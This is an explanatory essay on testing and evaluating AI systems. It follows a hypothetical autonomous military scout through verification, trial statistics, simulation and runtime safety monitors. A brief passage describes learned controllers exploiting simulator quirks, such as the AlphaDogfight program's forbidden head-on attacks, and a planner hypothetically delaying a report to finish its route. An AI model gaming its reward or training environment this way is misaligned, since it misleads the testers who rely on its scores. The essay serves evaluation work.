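People have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that researchers now have much more to measure, that many more of them are working on the problem, and that most sciences took decades to develop. They answer the objection that modern models are too complicated by arguing that theories of the parts can be useful before there is a theory of the whole, as the work on step sizes shows. They also accept that people care mostly about a model's high-level behaviour. They compare their own work to physics and research into a model's internal mechanisms to biology, and they think both are needed, along with a kind of psychology that studies behaviour directly.

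The most serious objection in the scout's case is that we need a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Someone who understood perfectly how networks learn would still need to know how snow changes a picture of a tank. Simon and colleagues agree that both theories are necessary. They list a theory of natural data among ten problems they expect learning mechanics to solve within the next decade, but an army buying vehicles now can't wait that long.

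Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Proponents of a theory of AI reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI, and that people need a theory they can follow if they want to oversee AI. The second claim depends most on how quickly AI improves. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) tested whether leading language models could predict the results of training runs. They did far better than chance, but often kept the same preference when a change of dataset should have reversed it. This weakness is worrying because testers mostly want to know what a change in the data will do. But the benchmark measured the models' judgement before any experiment, so it is weak evidence about what they could discover by running experiments.

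### DARPA's AI Quantified programme

Through its AI Quantified programme, DARPA is paying researchers to find out whether such predictions are possible. *Creating the AIQ Test* (DARPA, 2024) points out that the builders of bridges and jets can rely on mathematics, while a chatbot may give a different answer if someone rewords the question. The programme's hypothesis is that mathematics, together with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system can do, and when and why. The programme is about generative AI, but one of the six models named for its evaluations, ViT, is an image classifier.

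The call for proposals, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), divides the problem into three levels:

- Specific problems. Given a model's results on some tests, researchers predict its result on another. For the scout, they might use its scores at 300 m and 500 m to predict its score at 400 m.
- Classes of problems and their combinations. A scout that can recognise tanks behind hedges and tanks in rain may or may not recognise tanks behind hedges in rain. Researchers look for ways to work this out from the separate abilities.
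- Natural classes. Given a whole class of problems, researchers predict which design of model will do best, ideally before anyone trains it.

Teams in the first technical area develop the mathematics, and teams in the second test it on full-size models. No organisation can lead or join teams in both, which reduces the temptation to test a theory leniently. For specific problems, the target is a prediction within 5% of the test value.

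That target is demanding. If the scout detects 40% of tanks in snow, 5% of that is only 2 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, testers would need about 4,600 independent snowy pictures just to measure the detection rate that precisely, and the scout's test had 20.

The programme has two 18-month phases, the first for specific problems and classes and the second for combinations and designs. The research institute SRI International received its contract on 15 May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). If the other teams started at about the same time, the first phase would have ended in about November 2026. The software company Kitware leads testing under a $3.7 million contract, according to its announcement, *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Kitware's tool records each theoretical claim and its assumptions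 on an "evaluation card", then runs experiments that could prove the claim wrong. *MAGNET* described the tool as a prototype in late 2025.

There are no public figures yet for how often the predictions come within 5%. The programme's manager, Shafto, wrote in *Combining theory and benchmarks* in July 2026 that there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He promised to review the first year's progress in the talk itself. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports that his talk included work on using AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Such checks can rule out mistakes in the mathematics, but the programme needs its second group of teams because they can't establish that the assumptions are true of a scout in a wet field.

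The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a related DARPA-funded project to keep language models reliable when users reword questions, the data are new or somebody attacks the model.

### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification tries to prove that a finished network has a given property for every input in a specified region, rather than testing a sample of inputs. If the property doesn't hold, the verifier tries to find an input that violates it.

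Take a tiny network that receives the brightness of two pixels, t and r. It calculates

h₁ = max(0, t − r) and h₂ = max(0, r − t)

and its score for "tank" exceeds its score for "nothing" by

s = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂

The region is every picture in which both pixels have a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. The property is that the output is always "tank", so s must stay above zero. Testers couldn't try every picture, because that range contains infinitely many brightness values.

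A verifier first works out the limits of each part separately. The difference t − r lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2. These limits alone don't prove the result, because s would be −0.1 if h₁ and h₂ were both 0.2. But they can't both be 0.2, because one pixel can't be both brighter and darker than the other. So the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If t is at least r, then h₂ is zero, and if r is greater, then h₁ is zero. In both cases s is at least 0.1, so the output is "tank" for every picture in the region.

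Verification takes so much computation because of splitting. Each max(0, …) can create two cases, so 50 of them can create about 10¹⁵ cases. Modern verifiers avoid most of the splitting by calculating tighter limits, but they can still run out of time.

An annual competition tracks how well verification tools perform. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest, in Lisbon, which compared the tools' speed and the scale of problem they could handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's problems. A typical one might consist of a network that reads handwritten digits, one image, and a limit on how much each pixel may change. The tools had at most six hours for each set of problems,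 which could mean 3.6 minutes each for 100 images, on a computer with at most one graphics processor. At that rate, checking the scout's 4,000 test pictures would take ten days.

The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from the ACAS Xu networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, which have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters. Fewer than half the teams voted to put VGG-16 in the main track, so it went into a secondary one. The number of parameters is only part of the difficulty, since a large network can be easy to verify if the region of inputs is small enough. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

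The tools themselves can be wrong. In one competition, teams gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one, which discouraged guessing. One competitor, NNV, included a method that works better on large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

The main difficulty in verifying the scout's recognition model is describing the right region of inputs. It is easy to define mathematically the set of pictures in which every pixel's brightness is within 1% of its value in a given photograph, but that set contains only slightly noisy copies of the photograph. Turning the tank by ten degrees can change thousands of pixels by much more than 1%. Nobody has a formula for every possible picture of a tank in snow, so a verifier can't check the model on all of them.

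Verification suits a network with a few physical inputs much better. Suppose a small network controls the scout's brakes using its speed, the slope and the distance to an obstacle. An engineer can define a region covering every speed up to 20 km/h and every slope up to 15 degrees. One of the 2025 tools, CORA, can also analyse a network together with the vehicle it controls, such as checking that a car keeps a safe distance for some time. The proof would depend on the engineer's model of the brakes and the measured distance both being accurate. If the camera missed a wall, the scout could hit it even though the braking network behaved as proved.

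### The argument from medicine

Doctors often use drugs without a theory of how they work. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company has to show in well-controlled trials that the drug works, but doesn't have to explain how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it reduces inflammation, and researchers still disagree about how lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Perhaps good trials are also enough for a scout that found 97 tanks out of 100, even without a theory of how it finds them.

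A system can work dependably for years before anyone can prove that it will, which is a strong argument against demanding theory for its own sake. The drug lithium, for example, comes with no mathematical guarantee. The New Lines Institute (2026) writes that complex learned models are unreliable because they come without performance guarantees, but that conclusion doesn't follow.

The usual reply is that an enemy, unlike heart disease, changes the conditions on purpose. Suppose 5% of the tanks in a trial have steel cages welded over their turrets. The scout finds 96% of the tanks without cages and 40% of those with them, or 93% overall. If the enemy learns this and welds a cage onto every tank, the scout will find 40%. The trial result was accurate for the mixture of tanks tested, but the enemy no longer uses that mixture.

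Some diseases do adapt, though. Bacteria evolve resistance, so an old trial of penicillin is a poor guide to how well it will work on a resistant strain. Chemists knew that many resistant bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillins, so they combined amoxicillin with clavulanic acid, which blocks the enzyme. The less future patients will resemble those in a trial, the less comfortably doctors can rely on the trial alone and the more they need to know how the treatment works.

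The reply about enemies also has limits. An enemy can't change the terrain or the length of the day, and cages take steel and time to build. Trials can support claims about conditions the enemy doesn't control, much as they do for drugs. Testers can also use an opposing force that tries to beat the scout, so that the trial includes at least some of the enemy's tricks.

Theory may not solve the problem posed by an enemy either. Learning mechanics is mainly meant to predict average behaviour accurately, but an enemy looks for cases where a system does much worse than average. Formal verification covers the worst case, but only within regions that somebody can describe mathematically, and changes such as cages over turrets fall outside them.

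A correct explanation of what this one model relies on would help more against the cages than a general theory would. If the developers found that the model depends on the turret's outline, they could weld cages onto a few tanks for the next trial, before any enemy thought to do so.

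## Deciding how many trials to run and where

The scout is supposed to finish a 10 km route without human help 99 times out of 100. Testers can't work out its probability of finishing from theory, so they have to run it repeatedly and count how often it finishes. Each run occupies a test range and a recovery crew for up to three hours, so testers want to do only as many runs as they need to check the 99% figure.

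### Faultless runs

Let R be the scout's reliability, the true probability that it finishes a route. If the runs are independent, it finishes n in a row with probability Rⁿ. A poor scout can do this by luck, so testers choose n large enough to make such luck rare. For a level of confidence C, they need

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

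n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

rounded up to a whole number. For R = 0.99 and C = 0.95 that is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the scout needs 299 faultless runs, or nearly 3,000 km. Showing 99.9% reliability would take 2,995 runs. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any number of failures, would need about 15,000 runs to show even 99%.

The same formula gives the reliability that a perfect record supports, R = (1 − C)^(1/n). At 95% confidence, thirty runs without a failure support a reliability of only about 90.5%. A scout that fails almost one route in ten still has about a 5% chance of finishing its route every day for a month.

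A rule that allows no failures is hard on good scouts. One that fails only once in 1,000 routes still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. Testers can allow one failure if they do more runs. A poor scout can then pass either by finishing every run or by failing exactly one, so the condition becomes

Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

For 99% reliability, this takes 473 runs. The good scout now passes 92% of the time instead of 74%.

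The testers have to choose the rule before they start. Suppose they plan 299 runs but extend the test to 473 if they see one failure. A scout with a reliability of exactly 99% then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it gets a second try.

The 95% confidence level is a choice. *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, by Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, mentions that DOT&E used 80% when it reported to Congress on the Army's Stryker armoured vehicles. At that level the scout would need 161 faultless runs. Ideally, someone would weigh the cost of another hundred runs against the harm they might prevent. But analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, found no standard method of accounting for test costs, and studies of the benefits of testing often don't quantify them.

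### Copies that fail together

Multiplying R by itself is valid only if the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Suppose the testers send out ten scouts together on 30 mornings, which gives them 300 runs, one more than they need. Every scout carries the same network, so a low sun that blinds one will probably blind the others. If the results depend entirely on each morning's conditions, the testers have only 30 independent results, and 30 faultless mornings show only that R is at least 90.5%.

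Most trials fall somewhere between these extremes. If the runs come in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55, enough to show 94.7%. A faultless trial gives no way to estimate ρ, because all its results are the same. It is safer to send out two scouts on 150 mornings than ten on 30.

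Shared software matters even more in use. A commander might send three scouts down three roads and expect at least one to get through. If each fails independently 1% of the time, all three fail once in a million attempts. But if a tenth of the failures have a cause that stops every scout at once, all three fail about once in a thousand attempts, and a fourth identical scout would hardly change that.

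The formula also holds only if the scout stays the same. If it fails on run 200 and the developers correct the fault, the earlier runs were of a different version. Strictly, the count goes back to zero, although testers may be able to argue that a small update leaves some of the old evidence valid. The Department of Defense suggests plotting failures over time as developers fix them, to forecast when a system will be good enough. It warns that most of these growth curves don't account for changes in the environment, so a curve based on trials in a dry summer may overestimate how well the scout will perform in the autumn.

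The runs also have to resemble real use. The scout that fails on a fifth of wet routes and no dry ones would have a perfect record in 299 dry runs, but it would finish only 90% of its routes in a region where half of them are wet.

### Which conditions to try

Repeating a trial under the same conditions shows how much a system's results vary, but not how it will do under different conditions. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action. Its regulations require testers to use statistical methods, and these include methods for choosing which combinations to try.

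Even a modest list of factors produces too many combinations to test in full. Suppose the scout's testers settle on eight factors: ground, light, weather, dust, vegetation, traffic, camouflage and distance to the target. With three levels of each, such as dawn, noon and dusk for light, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. At four runs a day, testing each combination once would take about four and a half years.

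They could shorten the list by finding out which factors affect the model. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes one such experiment by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a group of universities that does research for the Pentagon. The centre's researchers developed the method for Project Maven on restricted radar images, then repeated it on public satellite photographs of aircraft. They left one kind of picture, such as those from one season, out of the training data, trained a small detector on the rest, and tested it on pictures with and without the missing feature. They trained 31 detectors in all.

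Image resolution, type of landscape and time of day had statistically significant effects on precision, detection rate and F1 score. Season affected only the detection rate. The researchers also included a factor with randomly assigned values, and it had no significant effect, which is some reassurance that the method wasn't just picking up noise.

For the scout's eight factors, leaving out one level at a time would take 24 detectors and a baseline, but it can miss a factor that matters only in combination with another. Leaving out pairs of levels would take another 252 detectors, and the Acquisition Innovation Research Center concedes that the number soon becomes unmanageable.

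### Factorial and pairwise designs

When only two or three factors remain, testers can try every combination, which statisticians call a full factorial design. It is the best way to find factors that make each other worse. The scout's detection rates might be:

| | No netting | Netting |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 96% | 90% |
| Light rain | 91% | 50% |

Rain alone lowers the share of tanks the scout finds by 5 percentage points, and netting alone lowers it by 6. With both, the scout finds only half the tanks, though a tester who changed one thing at a time would expect it to find about 85%.

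This design can mislead if each cell has too few tanks. Five detections out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. The design can also mislead if something outside it causes the difference. If the crew puts up the nets at lunchtime, every netted tank is tested in the afternoon sun. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (2023) describes the usual remedies, which are to put the runs in random order, repeat them, and group them into blocks with similar conditions. Here a block could be one afternoon that includes both netted and bare tanks.

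If all eight factors might matter, testers can settle for covering every pair of levels. There are 252 pairs, but each run covers 28 of them at once, so a computer can find a set of fewer than twenty runs that includes them all. With four factors, nine runs do the work of 81:

| Run | Ground | Light | Netting | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gravel | Dawn | None | 200 m |
| 2 | Gravel | Noon | Partial | 500 m |
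| 3 | Gravel | Dusk | Full | 800 m |
| 4 | Grass | Dawn | Partial | 800 m |
| 5 | Grass | Noon | Full | 200 m |
| 6 | Grass | Dusk | None | 500 m |
| 7 | Mud | Dawn | Full | 500 m |
| 8 | Mud | Noon | None | 800 m |
| 9 | Mud | Dusk | Partial | 200 m |

Choose any two columns, and each of their nine combinations appears exactly once.

A pairwise design suits an early search for faults, when runs are expensive and nobody knows which factors matter. But it will miss a failure that needs mud, dusk and full netting together, because no run has all three. If run 3 fails, nobody can tell whether the cause was netting at 800 m, netting at dusk or some other pair. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center calls this aliasing. It results from using so few runs, since the number of runs in a pairwise design grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

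Twenty faultless runs would show a reliability of only 86%, and even that would require the conditions to occur as often in the trial as in use. Trials designed to find faults usually depart from those proportions on purpose. The Department of Defense advises against spending expensive trials on conditions in which the team already knows that the AI will fail or easily succeed. That makes sense when the aim is to learn where the scout has trouble. But if most of its routes will be easy, most of the runs must be too when the aim is to estimate how often it will finish them.

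At a National Academies workshop on defence testing, Siddhartha Dalal presented designs that cover a broad range of combinations in a limited number of runs, and Jesse Poore presented software tests based on how people are likely to use the program. Testers who can do only one set of runs have to decide whether it is more important to cover many combinations or to test likely use.

### Filling the space and searching for the edge

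Distance and brightness vary continuously, so testing three levels of each can leave wide gaps. A space-filling design spreads the runs as evenly as possible. In a common version, the Latin hypercube, testers with 50 runs divide each factor's range into 50 slices and use each slice once. This works well in a simulation where performance changes smoothly, because analysts can fit a surface to the results and estimate performance between the tested points.

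It is bad at finding small regions where the system fails. If the scout fails only when each of three factors is within a particular tenth of its range, that region is a thousandth of the space, and fifty runs have about a 5% chance of hitting it.

When testers mainly want to know where a system starts to fail, they can search for that boundary. Suppose the scout detects a tank at 400 m but misses it at 800 m. They try 600 m, then 500 m or 700 m depending on the result. Five such steps narrow the gap from 400 m to 12.5 m, although each step needs several repeats because detection varies from run to run. Software can search across many factors in a similar way by adding simulated runs wherever the output changes fastest.

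The Department of Defense recommends boundary search for choosing where to hold live trials. It lists three tools, including the Range Adversarial Planning Tool for unmanned vehicles, but gives no results from them. It also says the simulation must be sufficiently representative. When live trials disagree with simulated ones, the department says the usual cause is a flaw in the simulation, which the team should fix before rerunning the batch.

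A search that concentrates trials along one boundary between success and failure may miss a separate group of failures elsewhere. Its failure rate can also make a good autonomous scout look unreliable, because about half the runs near a boundary will fail wherever that boundary lies.

### Stopping early

A sequential plan sets rules for when to stop testing, which testers apply as results come in. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the standard version in the 1940s. After each run, testers calculate how probable the results so far would be if the scout were bad, and divide that by how probable they would be if it were good. They stop when this ratio is large or small enough.

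In this example, a good scout fails one route in 1,000, a bad one fails one in 100, and testers accept a 5% risk of rejecting a good scout and a 5% risk of passing a bad one. Under Wald's rules, the scout passes after 326 runs without a failure. Each failure adds about 255 runs to that target, and a second failure within the first 185 runs ends the trial with a rejection. The fixed plan that allowed one failure needed 473 runs, 147 more than a scout with a perfect record needs under Wald's rules.

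A sequential plan works well when runs happen one at a time and each result is clear immediately, but the trial may stop before conditions change. For example, if a scout vehicle starts its trial in June and passes in August, it will not have been tested in October mud.

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center applied a related idea to the Stryker. Its researchers looked for the point in the accumulating test data where each version of the vehicle had clearly met or missed its requirement, and calculated how many test miles the Army could have saved. They didn't publish the mileages in their summary.

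### Reusing earlier evidence

By the time soldiers get the scout, its engineers may have driven it for months. Bayesian statistics lets analysts count some of those runs. Before the trial, analysts describe what they believe about the scout's reliability as a probability distribution, called the prior. They then update it with the new results.

If every reliability from 0 to 1 starts out equally likely, then after k faultless runs the probability that R is below 0.99 is 0.99^(k+1). Getting that down to 5% takes 298 runs. Now suppose the engineers have already recorded 200 faultless runs. The number of new runs depends on how much weight the old ones get:

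| Weight given to each earlier run | New faultless runs needed |
|---|---|
| None | 298 |
| Half | 198 |
| Full | 98 |

Two hundred runs, or two-thirds of the trial, depend on a judgement about how closely the engineers' runs resembled real use. *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation* (2025) points out that the method turns such assumptions into numbers. This at least lets a reviewer see and argue about them.

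The Stryker's 2003 tests, which Dickinson and colleagues analysed, show how much the weight given to developmental data can matter. The Army required an average of 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures that put a vehicle out of service. In developmental testing the vehicles drove 192,793 miles with 131 aborts, or one every 1,472 miles. In operational testing, with different roads, drivers and mission lengths, they drove 66,749 miles with 68 aborts, or one every 982 miles (95% confidence interval 774 to 1,264). Anyone who gave the developmental miles full weight would have overestimated the vehicles' reliability in operational testing. Dickinson and colleagues say that reliability typically drops by 20 to 50% in operational tests of vehicles.

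Ignoring the miles driven in developmental testing can also leave a reliability estimate very imprecise. The Commander's Vehicle, a version of the Stryker, had one abort in 8,494 miles of operational testing. From that alone, its average distance between aborts could be anywhere from 1,525 to 335,495 miles. In developmental testing it had averaged fewer than 2,200 miles between aborts, and its design had changed little since.

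Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, combined both phases and all the versions in one model that allowed for the drop between phases. This narrowed the intervals and made the estimate for the Commander's Vehicle more believable. The model also gave an estimate for the ambulance version, which had no aborts in 1,967 miles, by using data from the other seven versions. This is reasonable because the versions share a chassis, but an unusual fault in the ambulance's equipment would hardly affect the estimate.

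Their second example, an invented family of future vehicles, is more worrying. In the model's results, all four vehicles became more reliable from one test phase to the next, while separate analyses showed growth in only two. But the model was built on the assumption that reliability would grow, which made this result almost inevitable. Fronczyk and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking how much such assumptions affect the results.

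An analyst can set the weight of old data by hand or let the model estimate it from how well the phases agree. If the scout had no failures in either phase, their agreement would be little help in setting the weight, because a trial with no failures can't show whether failures have become more common. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods* advises using these techniques when the earlier data are relevant and defensible, and keeping the prior loose enough for new data to change the estimate. If engineers had tested the scout only on clean, dry tracks, those results would not be relevant to a trial in a muddy field.

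### What an explanation is worth

Suppose the scout failed twice during a rainy month of early tests, both times on wet routes. The engineers conclude that drops on the lens hide the edge of the track, and they fit a wiper. One route in twenty will be wet in service. How many runs do the testers now need to show 99% reliability?

If they ignore the explanation, they need 299 ordinary ones. If the engineers are right that the scout fails only in the wet, it can fail on up to a fifth of wet routes and still average 99%. The testers therefore have to show 80% reliability on wet routes, and by the same formula that takes

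ln(0.05) / ln(0.8) = 13.4

or 14 faultless runs. The 299 ordinary runs would have included about 15 wet ones anyway. The explanation replaces the rest, because it says the dry runs would all have succeeded.

It could also be wrong. Perhaps the lens was never the problem, and glare from wet ground under a low sun makes the scout fail on half its wet routes. Or perhaps a fault that has nothing to do with rain stops it on 2.5% of all routes, and the early failures were wet only because it was a wet month. In either case the scout fails on 2.5% of its routes overall, and the wiper hasn't helped. The chance that it passes anyway depends on how the testers use the explanation:

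| Trial | Runs | Passes if the cause is glare | Passes if the cause is unrelated to rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary routes | 299 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Sprayed lens on cloudy days | 14 | 100% | 70% |
| Naturally wet routes, plus dry ones | 14 + 100 | 0.006% | 6% |

Spraying the lens tests only the cause the engineers suspect. Waiting for real rain takes no more runs and also exposes the system to glare. The hundred dry runs protect against the other mistake, and the trial still needs 185 fewer runs than the ordinary one. But those dry runs alone show only 97% reliability in dry weather, so the 99% figure still depends partly on the explanation being right.

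To get reliable explanations of a system's behavior, the Department of Defense recommends recording what happens inside it during a trial, including sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and the path to each decision. These records can help testers tell a coding error from a faulty sensor or a lack of training data, each of which would call for different trials next. The department warns that the volume of data can be overwhelming and that the records may still not explain a learned component.

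The wiper explanation is easy to check before anyone plans a trial around it. On a dry, cloudy day, the engineers can switch the wiper off, spray the lens and send the scout down a track it has always completed. If it keeps completing the track with a wet lens, they should look for another cause.

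## Moving from simulation to live trials with soldiers and an opponent

Even with the wiper explanation, the scout's testers need 114 runs on a range. Before spending that much time outdoors, the developers can send the scout down thousands of simulated routes, where crashes do no damage. They then replace the simulated parts with real ones, until a complete vehicle is driving over real ground with some soldiers in charge of it and others trying to fool it.

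### From the computer to the range

A simulator for the scout models the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings. It renders what the camera would see, sends the image to the scout's software, and moves the simulated vehicle as the software commands. The Department of Defense recommends running the actual vehicle software where practical, because a simplified copy may not make the same mistakes. It also recommends that the government own the simulator, so that developers don't control the test of their own product.

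Testing a thousand three-hour routes outdoors would take 3,000 hours. Fifty computers, each running a simulator at twenty times real speed, can complete them in three hours. But some planning software works properly only at real speed, in which case the same computers would need two and a half days.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the developers connect real parts, such as the scout's own computer and brakes, to the simulator. This is a good way to find timing problems. Suppose the recognition model takes 0.1 seconds per picture on an office computer but 0.3 seconds on the scout's computer when it gets hot. At 5 metres per second, the scout travels an extra metre before it reacts. A software-only simulation would miss this unless the developers had included the delay.

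The developers can also start driving outdoors before the real vehicle exists, by putting its camera and software on a surrogate platform such as a golf buggy. DARPA did something similar in RACER, a programme to develop fast autonomous off-road driving, which used vehicles based on a Polaris buggy. Crashing a surrogate is cheap, but the department warns that surrogates may not behave like the full-sized system, may have less computing power, and can fail to reveal problems that arise only when all the real parts work together.

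Mixed tests combine live participants (real people with real equipment), virtual ones (real people operating simulated equipment) and constructive ones (simulated people operating simulated equipment). For example, a real scout could drive across a range in Maryland while a soldier in Texas flies a simulated drone above it. A computer could add thirty enemy tanks to the scout's camera images, since no test range could easily provide that many foreign tanks.

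ATEC demonstrated a network for such tests in October 2023. According to *ATEC accelerating Multi-Domain Operations virtual testing capabilities* (Grubb, 2025), the demonstration ran seven scenarios with more than 60 live systems, virtual assets and constructive simulations, and turned raw data into charts in under a minute. ATEC has since used the network to link laboratories, hardware-in-the-loop facilities and outdoor ranges. The network solves a hard engineering problem, but testers still need to know whether a scout that finds a simulated tank would find a real one.

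### Predicting a live run, then comparing

To validate a simulator, testers use it to predict the result of a live trial, write the prediction down, run the trial and compare. Here is how that might go for the scout, with 50 real tanks in each condition:

| Condition | Simulator's prediction | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, no netting | 95% | 48 of 50 (96%) |
| Dry, netting | 91% | 45 of 50 (90%) |
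| Light rain, no netting | 90% | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Light rain, netting | 85% | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The first three predictions are about as close as anyone could expect with 50 tanks, but the last is much further off. If the true rate were 85%, chance would usually move the result by about five percentage points, but the result differed from the prediction by 35. Perhaps real netting sags and darkens when it gets wet, and the simulated netting doesn't. Until the developers fix the error, testers can use the simulator for dry netting but not for wet.

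After the repair, the simulator will probably give about 50% for wet netting, but this is very little evidence that it is accurate, because the developers adjusted it to give that result. The testers need a new prediction for a trial that the developers haven't seen, such as one with wet netting at a different distance.

The department advises comparing the variability of the results as well as their average. Suppose the simulated scout and the real one both stop 1 metre short of a barrier on average, but the standard deviation is 0.1 metres in simulation and 0.4 metres in reality. If the distances follow a bell curve, the simulated scout never hits the barrier in practice, while the real one hits it about once in 160 attempts.

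A harder problem is that testers most want a simulator for conditions they can't stage, so they can't check its predictions against a live trial. How far they can trust a prediction depends on which part of the simulator it comes from. Engineers understand braking well enough to calculate it for a slope nobody has tried. They have no equally good theory of how a blizzard affects a neural network's ability to recognize a tank, so good predictions in sunshine are weak evidence that the simulator will be accurate in snow.

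### When the system learns the simulator

Some software learns to drive in the simulator by trial and error. It tries actions, receives points for progress, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. If the simulated hedges have no solid branches, the scout will learn to drive through them because it is quick, which raises its score in the simulator but makes it worse at driving outdoors.

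Success in simulation depends heavily on the simulation's rules. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials in August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position and relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which the Air Force's training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. These attacks worked well in the simulation, but the score was little evidence of how the program would perform in a real aircraft with imperfect sensors and a pilot on board.

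Developers can make a simulator's quirks harder to exploit by randomly varying properties such as friction, lighting and delays between training runs. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand, entirely in simulation, to turn a Rubik's Cube. The real hand then solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the solution took 15 face turns, and in 20% when it took 26. It is impressive that the skill transferred, but an army would not accept an autonomous scout that failed that often.

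Testers can also keep a second simulator, made by different people, that the developers never use for training. If the scout finishes 99% of its routes in the first simulator and 80% in the second, it may have learned something that is true only of the first. The second could also be less realistic, so the testers would have to run the scout outdoors to find out.

### Runtime assurance

The first live runs of a vehicle that has driven mainly in simulation are dangerous, but testers would learn little by keeping it to walking pace. Runtime assurance lets them run more demanding trials. A simple, trusted monitor runs beside the complex software and takes over when the vehicle is about to leave safe limits. The monitor has no learned parts, so engineers can check all of it.

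Suppose the scout is crossing dry grass at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), with a laser scanner measuring the distance to whatever is ahead. Ten times a second, the monitor does the following:

1. It reads the speed v and the free distance ahead.
2. It calculates the stopping distance, d = vt + v²/2a, where t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. If t is 0.4 seconds and a is 4 m/s², d is 2 + 3.1 = 5.1 m.
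3. It adds a margin. The scout moves 0.5 m between checks, the laser can be wrong by 0.5 m, and the designers want 1 m to spare. The total is 7.1 m.
4. If the free distance is more than 7.1 m, the monitor does nothing. If it is less, the monitor cuts off the planner's commands and brakes.
5. When the scout has stopped, the monitor records the event. It returns control once the planner proposes a path with enough room.

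The planner might steer towards a wall because its network has misclassified the wall as fog. The monitor stops the scout anyway, without any explanation of the error.

But the monitor depends on its own assumptions. On wet grass the deceleration might be only 2 m/s², and the scout would need 8.3 m to stop, or 10.3 m with the margin. A monitor still set for dry grass would brake too late, and the scout could hit the wall at about 10 km/h. On a wet downhill slope of 10 degrees, gravity cancels most of the remaining grip and the stopping distance grows to 49 m. On a slope steeper than about 11.5 degrees, the scout would keep sliding however early it braked.

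The Department of Defense calls setting such boundaries a significant challenge, because several conditions change at once and the monitor must adjust to them. A monitor permanently set for a steep, wet slope would be safe but would keep stopping the scout on ordinary tracks. A better design measures the slope and lowers the speed limit accordingly. At 2 metres per second, the scout can stop on the wet 10-degree slope in about 8 metres.

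The idea has a good record in aircraft. The US Air Force credits an automatic system on its F-16s with saving more than ten pilots by taking over and pulling up when a crash into the ground is imminent. Aircraft also show that stopping isn't always the safe response. Even the scout might be in more danger standing still in the open than driving on.

The monitor protects only against hazards that somebody has defined and its sensors can measure, so it won't detect that the recognition model has missed a tank. It can also make a poor planner look reliable. Suppose the scout finishes all of 100 routes, but the monitor had to prevent a collision 30 times. If the monitor fails in one of every 100 emergencies, the scout will collide only about once in 330 routes. On wet slopes where the monitor's assumptions are wrong, however, the scout could collide 30 times in the next 100 routes. Testers should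 therefore report interventions alongside finished routes.

Human drivers are another safeguard. The Army began testing commercial self-driving cars and vans at Fort Benning, Georgia, in November 2026. Human drivers spend the first weeks mapping approved routes, and the programme excludes sensitive routes. Performance evaluations follow in phases, as Nieberg (2026) describes in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*.

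### Recording what the system perceived and chose

Suppose the scout drives past a tank without reporting it. The recognition model may have missed the tank. Or the model may have detected it, but the planner wrongly placed it behind a ridge, outside the area the scout was assigned to watch. Or the planner may have located the tank correctly but delayed the report to finish the route on time. Each fault needs a different repair, but an observer at the roadside can't tell which one occurred.

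In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, written for IDA, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) divide a machine's decision into perceiving, reasoning and selecting an action. They argue that testers can't tell from mission results alone which stage failed, so they need internal records like those the Department of Defense recommends. They acknowledge that some software doesn't divide neatly into these stages.

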